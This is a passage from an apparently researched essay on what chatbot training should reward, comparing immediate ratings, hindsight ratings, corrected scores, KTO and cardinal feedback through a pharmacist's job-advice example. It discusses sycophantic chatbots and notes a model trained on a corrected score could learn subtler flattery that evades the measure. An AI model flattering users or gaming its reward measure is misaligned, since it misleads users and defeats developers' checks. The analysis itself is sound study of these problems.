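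She may really feel better, in which case her experienced utility has risen and the 7 is accurate. Or she may feel much the same but now use the scale differently, rating an ordinary shift a 7 because she compares it with her worst ones. Either way, the higher score does not show that accepting the situation was better than complaining to the hospital. Similarly, the dialysis patients' moods were almost as good as healthy people's, but that is no reason to leave kidney disease untreated.

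Judging by choice has the same problem. If the pharmacist asks for advice only after she has adapted, she may prefer an answer that describes the staffing as normal.

### Three replies

One reply is to ask what people would endorse if they were properly informed. In the student's case, a researcher could describe both six-month outcomes to him at the start, including how his attitude to writing would change, and ask which he would want. At the end, the researcher could explain what had changed his mind and ask whether he was glad of the change. If he endorses it both times, there is less reason to suspect manipulation.

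Raters who have lived through an outcome may still not be informed about it. The programmers in METR's trial had worked with AI and still misjudged its effect, so they would have needed to see the measured times to be informed. Even informed raters can judge badly, for example by blaming sound advice for an unlucky result.

People may not even have settled preferences for information to reveal. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2025) traces Kahneman's changing views on this. In their work on prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people would normally correct their departures from rational choice if they could. Kahneman later rejected the economist Charles Plott's similar idea that people discover consistent preferences through practice. Sugden and Kahneman then debated by email whether his criticism of Plott was compatible with his views on *libertarian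 paternalism*, the policy of steering people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose.

If the student's answer depends on which outcome the researcher describes first, there may be no informed preference to find. Information can still correct a false belief, such as the belief that a television is 8K, even if it doesn't reveal what the person wants most deeply.

A second reply is to use several measures at once. Asking the pharmacist separately about her average mood and the length of each bad period, as Kahneman and colleagues suggest for remembered experiences, could reduce duration neglect. Comparing her reports during the month with her rating afterwards would show how much memory had changed her assessment.

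Using several measures helps only if their errors differ. The programmers forecast a 24% time saving and later estimated 20%. Someone with only those two figures might have thought they confirmed each other, but both were wrong in the same direction. METR similarly notes that most people's answers to its survey were reasonably consistent, but that the survey could not show whether they were true. A measure that does not depend on the person's opinion, such as the time a task took, is therefore especially useful when one exists.

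The third reply is to leave the choice to the user. Sugden had earlier proposed such a standard in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), which values people's opportunities to get what they want without assuming that their wants are consistent. A chatbot could follow this approach by letting users choose blunt criticism, encouragement or help with a long-term goal, and by letting them change their minds. The pharmacist could say that she is willing to be less happy for a year, which no satisfaction score would show.

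Letting people choose freely respects sacrifices they make knowingly, but it relies on decision utility again. Most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment picked the sycophantic chatbot, despite the social cost that the longer trial found. Choosing a chatbot's general manner in advance might be less affected by the pleasure of a particular compliment, but someone who has never used a blunt chatbot still has to predict how much they would like one. Free choice also doesn't protect other people affected by the advice.

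### Tasks where satisfaction is the wrong test

For some requests, neither the first rating nor a later one is the right standard, because an answer can be wrong without anyone becoming dissatisfied. A program that calculates medicine doses is faulty if it gives the wrong dose for children, even if its owner has only used it for adults and is delighted with it. Waiting for a later rating would help only if someone noticed the fault in the meantime.

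Running tests is a better check than asking the owner, although tests can miss problems too. According to METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that recent AI agents wrote for a standard benchmark and that passed its tests. The maintainers' judgement is still human feedback, but they understand the code and are judging it rather than reporting how satisfied they feel.

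Later satisfaction is also an unreliable measure of whether a translation is faithful. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to translate a letter to her landlord into a language she cannot read, and the translation says she will leave in May when she wrote March. She may be satisfied with it until the landlord asks for two more months of rent. If the mistake is in a sentence that never matters, she may always be satisfied with an unfaithful translation. A faithful translation of the landlord's angry reply might upset her, but a gentler version that pleased her would be a worse translation.

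Many requests combine both kinds of question. Answer B calculates how much of the pharmacist's pay rise the commute will use up, and that calculation is right or wrong regardless of how she later feels about the job. Her later satisfaction is relevant to whether the remaining money was worth the drive.

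## What should a model be rewarded for?

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, so a developer has to decide what that number should measure. The table compares five possible reward targets.

| Reward target | Data it needs | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading-time rating | A choice or score from someone who has read the answer | None | Missing facts, mispredicted feelings, the appeal of a pleasant answer |
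| Corrected reading-time rating | The same, plus a small sample of answers that people rated both early and late | The average error for each kind of answer | Errors specific to one answer, and errors in the late ratings |
| Hindsight rating | A rating after a real or simulated outcome | Ignorance of how things turned out | Faulty memory, outcome bias, changed standards, too few replies |
| Predicted long-term outcome | Early signals from new users and complete records from earlier ones | Judging before slow effects appear | Effects that the early signals miss, and a badly chosen outcome |
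| Written principles or checkable criteria | A list of requirements, and a person or program to apply it | Dependence on whether the user liked the answer | Gaps in the list, mistakes in applying it, and its writers' own misjudgements |

The corrected rating and the predicted outcome both rely on older data to estimate something that has not happened yet. A developer can correct a rating as soon as the user gives it, but usually has to wait for data on what the user does next before applying a method such as the surrogate index.

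### One pair of answers, five scores

The two answers to the pharmacist show how the choice of target matters. Answer A congratulates her and recommends taking the job. Answer B works out what the commute will cost and suggests asking about night shifts. The scores below are invented and can be compared only within a row.

| Reward target | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading-time rating, out of 10 | 8 | 7 | A |
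| Corrected rating, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.6 | B |
| Hindsight rating after a month, out of 10 | 4 | 7 | B |
| Predicted satisfaction with work after a year, out of 10 | 6.8 | 6.5 | A |
| Criteria met, out of 4 | 1 | 4 | B |

She enjoys reading A more, so it ranks higher at first. The correction reverses the order because flattering answers have tended to lose more of their appeal than other answers. A month later, after working two weeks of night shifts, which A never mentioned, she lowers her rating of it.

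The predicted rating a year ahead is again higher for A. Suppose the developer's records show that people who moved to a larger employer rated their work 7 after a year, and people who stayed rated it 6. If 80% of those who read an answer like A move, and 50% of those who read one like B, the predicted rating is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 for A and 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5 for B.

This does not show that A is the better answer. The people who moved may have been the ones suited to a larger employer, and those who hesitated might have been less happy there. Readers of B who accept the job have also asked about nights first, so they may choose better. If they averaged 8 after a year, B would score 7.0, which is higher than A's score.

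The criteria in the last row are that the answer contains no errors, mentions the main costs, points out missing information and leaves the decision to her. A meets only the first. If the developer had instead asked for warmth and a clear recommendation, A would have won, so written criteria reflect the opinions of whoever writes them.

### Why choices alone cannot reveal the mistake

If people's clicks contain errors, a developer might hope to find the errors by collecting more clicks. But two very different explanations can predict exactly the same ones:

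| Answer that would serve her better | Her error | Chance that she picks A |
|---|---|---|
| A, by 1 point | None | 73% |
| B, by 2 points | Overrates A by 3 points | 73% |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which is what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). Any reward function is compatible with any observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

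A planner can also have an opposite, −*p*, which does for any reward function what *p* would do for its negative. Reversing both the planner and the wants then changes nothing that anyone can observe:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Someone who wants flattery and is good at getting it behaves exactly like someone who wants to avoid flattery and always chooses wrongly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not help distinguish the two.

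Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not help rule out the second description either, though most people would reject it as absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The program for "She wants whatever she does, and does it perfectly" needs little more than a record of her behaviour. A realistic account needs a longer program because it has to separate her wants from her biases, and the program for the exact opposite account is hardly any longer. Program length depends on the programming language, so they make this argument only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

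A developer needs an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption* and say that observation alone cannot supply it. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. Few would deny that a shopper who needed 8K and believed a false claim about a television made a mistake in buying it.

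A small set of paired early and late ratings helps a developer use an assumption of this kind. The pairs measure how far the two judgements differ, but the developer has to decide which to trust. Suppose people like the pharmacist prefer A by 1 point on the day and B by 2 points a month later. If the developer assumes that the later rating is closer to what they want, the data favour the second explanation in the table and put the error at 3 points. Without that assumption, the later rating is only more behaviour to explain, and these people may have been right on the day and remembered badly afterwards.

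### A simple correction

With paired ratings, a developer can estimate how much to adjust the early ones:

$$H_i = \alpha + \beta R_i + \gamma x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

*R<sub>i</sub>* is the reading-time rating of answer *i*, and *H<sub>i</sub>* is its hindsight rating. *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 otherwise, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is the part of *H<sub>i</sub>* that the other terms do not explain. The developer finds the values of *α*, *β* and *γ* that best fit the paired ratings, then uses them to predict *H<sub>i</sub>* for the far larger number of answers that have only a reading-time rating.

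The pharmacist's corrected scores use *α* = 1, *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = −1.5. Answer A gets 1 + 0.8 × 8 − 1.5 = 5.9, and B gets 1 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6. Without the term for flattery, A would get 7.4 and still score higher than B. A correction based only on the rating cannot reverse the order of two answers as long as *β* is positive, so the developer also has to know something about the answers.

The sample can be fairly small. If late ratings typically differ from the prediction by 2 points and half the answers are flattering, a developer can use 400 pairs to estimate the penalty for flattery to within about 0.4 points. With 71 pairs, the number BITE collected, the margin would be about 0.9 even if every pair came from a different person. If only 2% of users answer a follow-up question, the developer has to ask 20,000 people to get 400 pairs.

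Besides a trustworthy late rating, the correction requires that people who reply resemble those who don't, at least among users who gave the same early rating to the same kind of answer. Flattery must also do about as much harm in answers about recipes as in answers about careers, or the developer needs a separate penalty for each. If people follow only the answers they find promising, the late ratings will provide little information about the others, so it is safer to assign answers at random.

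The most fragile assumption is that the relationship still holds after training. A model trained on the corrected score is penalized only for flattery that the developer's measure detects, so it could learn subtler flattery. In *RLHS*, early ratings predicted true utility for the honest chatbot but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. A developer would therefore have to collect new pairs after each round of training.

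### KTO and the utility behind a choice

A developer can also change how training uses a rating. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based a training method on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and losses weigh more. In experiments with money, the typical value of an outcome *z*, with reference point *z*<sub>0</sub>, was

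$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z-z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

A gain of $100 therefore has a value of about 58, and a loss of $100 has a value of about −129.

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, treats an answer as a gain or a loss for the user. It needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and no rival answer. Its measure of an answer's value starts from how much training has changed the answer's probability:

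$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *π<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that the starting model gave it. The reference point *z*<sub>0</sub> is roughly the average of *r* over the model's own answers. With the default settings, the penalty for a desirable answer is

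$$1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

and for an undesirable one *r* and *z*<sub>0</sub> change places. In this formula *β* controls how quickly the penalty levels off, and 0.1 usually works well. A desirable answer at the reference point has a penalty of 0.5. At 10 above it the penalty is 0.27, and at 50 above it is 0.007, so raising the answer's probability further gains almost nothing. The penalty also levels off far below the reference point, where it is close to 1. This protects the model from mislabelled answers, but it can also make training neglect good answers that are hard to learn.

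Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, replacing DPO with KTO raised a model's score on a set of maths problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after the team discarded 90% of the desirable examples.

These results concern the quality of the trained models, not whether users were later satisfied. KTO models decision utility, despite the link with experienced utility that Kahneman's name might suggest. It draws on prospect theory, which describes choices and whose parameters researchers estimated from choices between sums of money. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, KTO makes flattery more likely, whatever those users think a month later.

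The default version of KTO also doesn't closely model how people choose, because it gives gains and losses equal weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried giving undesirable answers twice the weight of desirable ones, close to the human ratio of 2.25, and the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They chose the settings that trained the best models, and suggest that more weight on losses may suit tasks such as avoiding toxic text.

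They also proved that choices between answers do not determine how much people value them. Scoring two answers 1 and 0 predicts the same choices as scoring them 3 and 2, but if the reference point is 1.5, both answers are losses under the first scoring and gains under the second. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down shows which side of the reference point an answer was on. However, that point may be what the user has come to expect from a chatbot rather than the neutral feeling that total utility needs as its zero.

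KTO could be useful for delayed feedback because a person who reports back a month later has usually followed only one answer. The developer could label that answer by its hindsight rating and train on it without inventing a rejected alternative. The labels don't have to reflect what users like. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

### Recording how much better an answer is

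A click records which answer a person preferred, but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes small improvements on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one, although the first provides far more value.

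They prove that no method using only such comparisons, called *ordinal* feedback, can always find the model a developer most prefers. Two developers could agree about which answer is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Their data would be identical, so any method would choose the same model for both, and that model would be wrong for one of them.

*Cardinal* feedback records how much better a rater finds one answer than the other. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. This question took the raters only about 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better answer. Training then moves the difference between the two answers' scores toward the amount the rater would pay.

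In a small test, raters also chose between two models that differed on just three prompts. The method using payments picked the model the rater preferred in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for DPO. The results of full training were more mixed:

| Share of cases where the model favoured the preferred answer | DPO | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by what raters would pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
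| Difference mainly of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Difference mainly of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Training with payments hardly changed how often the model was right, but some of its success came to depend on substance rather than style. That could help if style accounts for much of an answer's appeal on first reading.

The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a rater. A bigger problem for measuring later satisfaction is that the raters named their sums when they read the answers. Someone who would pay $5 for the flattering answer is reporting decision utility in more detail than a click does, but the report may contain the same error. Distinction bias could also make the sums too high, because the raters saw both answers side by side.

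Cardinal feedback and late feedback therefore solve different problems, and a developer could combine them by asking the pharmacist, a month after she started the job, how much she would have paid to have read B instead of A. Her answer would show how much the difference mattered to her once she knew about the nights.

### What developers say they aim for

Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they want more than immediate approval. OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. After the sycophantic update of April 2025, it changed how it uses feedback and began working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign of usefulness, although returning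 is still a choice and so measures decision utility.

OpenAI's fuller statement is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and that human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

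These values would favour answer B, but they do not make the pharmacist's later satisfaction the goal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticises many of its new examples because they have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Written principles are least useful as a reward target in those cases.

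Anthropic uses its equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), directly in training. It says that Claude should give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as to immediate interests. Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage people to rely on it when that is not in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection", as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. The document also says that people should leave a conversation feeling better off, without Claude imposing its own idea of what is good for them.

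These aims require different measurements. Researchers can ask people the same day whether they feel better off after a conversation, but a flattering answer from the model could score well. Measuring long-term flourishing would take months of follow-up. What a person would endorse on reflection is a hypothetical judgement, and nobody can record it without first helping the person to reflect.

A stated aim also differs from a training signal. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that the Spec describes the behaviour the company wants but leaves out the training recipe, and that different behaviours need different methods. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or time on the site that does not benefit them.

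| | Stated aim | Disclosed about training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lasting usefulness, and people's ability to choose for themselves | Rankings by contractors for InstructGPT; thumbs ratings as an extra reward in April 2025; a later change in how it uses feedback, without naming the signals; tests of whether models follow the Spec |
| Anthropic | Long-term flourishing, and reliance that people would endorse | The constitution shapes training, but Anthropic does not say in it how much any rating or principle counts towards the reward |

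OpenAI also worked with over 90 physicians on criteria for evaluating how models handle long conversations, including ones with people in distress. It does not say whether it also rewards models for meeting these criteria. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. None of these documents shows that either company rewards its models for satisfaction measured after people have acted on an answer.

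### Which target suits which request?

For factual requests, checkable criteria are best, because a user's satisfaction doesn't make a date or a dose correct. Ratings can still help to choose between two correct answers, since readers know which one they found clearer. A developer could check correctness first and use ratings only for answers that pass, so that a high rating can't make up for an error.

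Practical requests vary in how soon people can judge the result. Someone who asks how to fix a dripping tap will know by the evening whether the advice worked, and luck plays little part, so a hindsight rating is easy to collect and informative. The pharmacist's decision takes months to play out and depends heavily on luck. For advice on decisions like hers, a developer could use criteria for the arithmetic and the missing facts, and a corrected rating for the rest. The paired ratings behind the correction would come from many people, so individual luck would tend to average out.

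Part of the purpose of answering an emotional request is to affect how the person feels. If someone who has just lost a parent finds a reply comforting, the rating they give when they read it measures a real benefit. It does not measure effects on the rest of their life, and neither did the later ratings in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of sycophantic AI. Rewarding later satisfaction with the chatbot could even train a model to make people depend on it. It would be safer to reward comfort within written limits, such as bans on endorsing false beliefs and on discouraging contact with friends, and to use randomised trials to check how people are doing away from the chatbot.

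For educational requests, the reward should depend on a test that the student takes later and without help. Even a rating given after an exam can miss the harm, as it would have with the Turkish pupils. Testing students some weeks later would be better than testing them soon after, but a developer who cannot wait that long could use an early test to predict the later result.

This target makes sense only if the person wants to learn. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) includes an example in which a developer sets up the model as a maths tutor that gives only hints, and a student tells it to solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because the developer's instruction outranks the student's. Without such an instruction, the student may only want the solution. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider whether the person has said they want to improve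 their own abilities. A developer could consider the same thing before deciding whether to reward a finished solution or a good test score.
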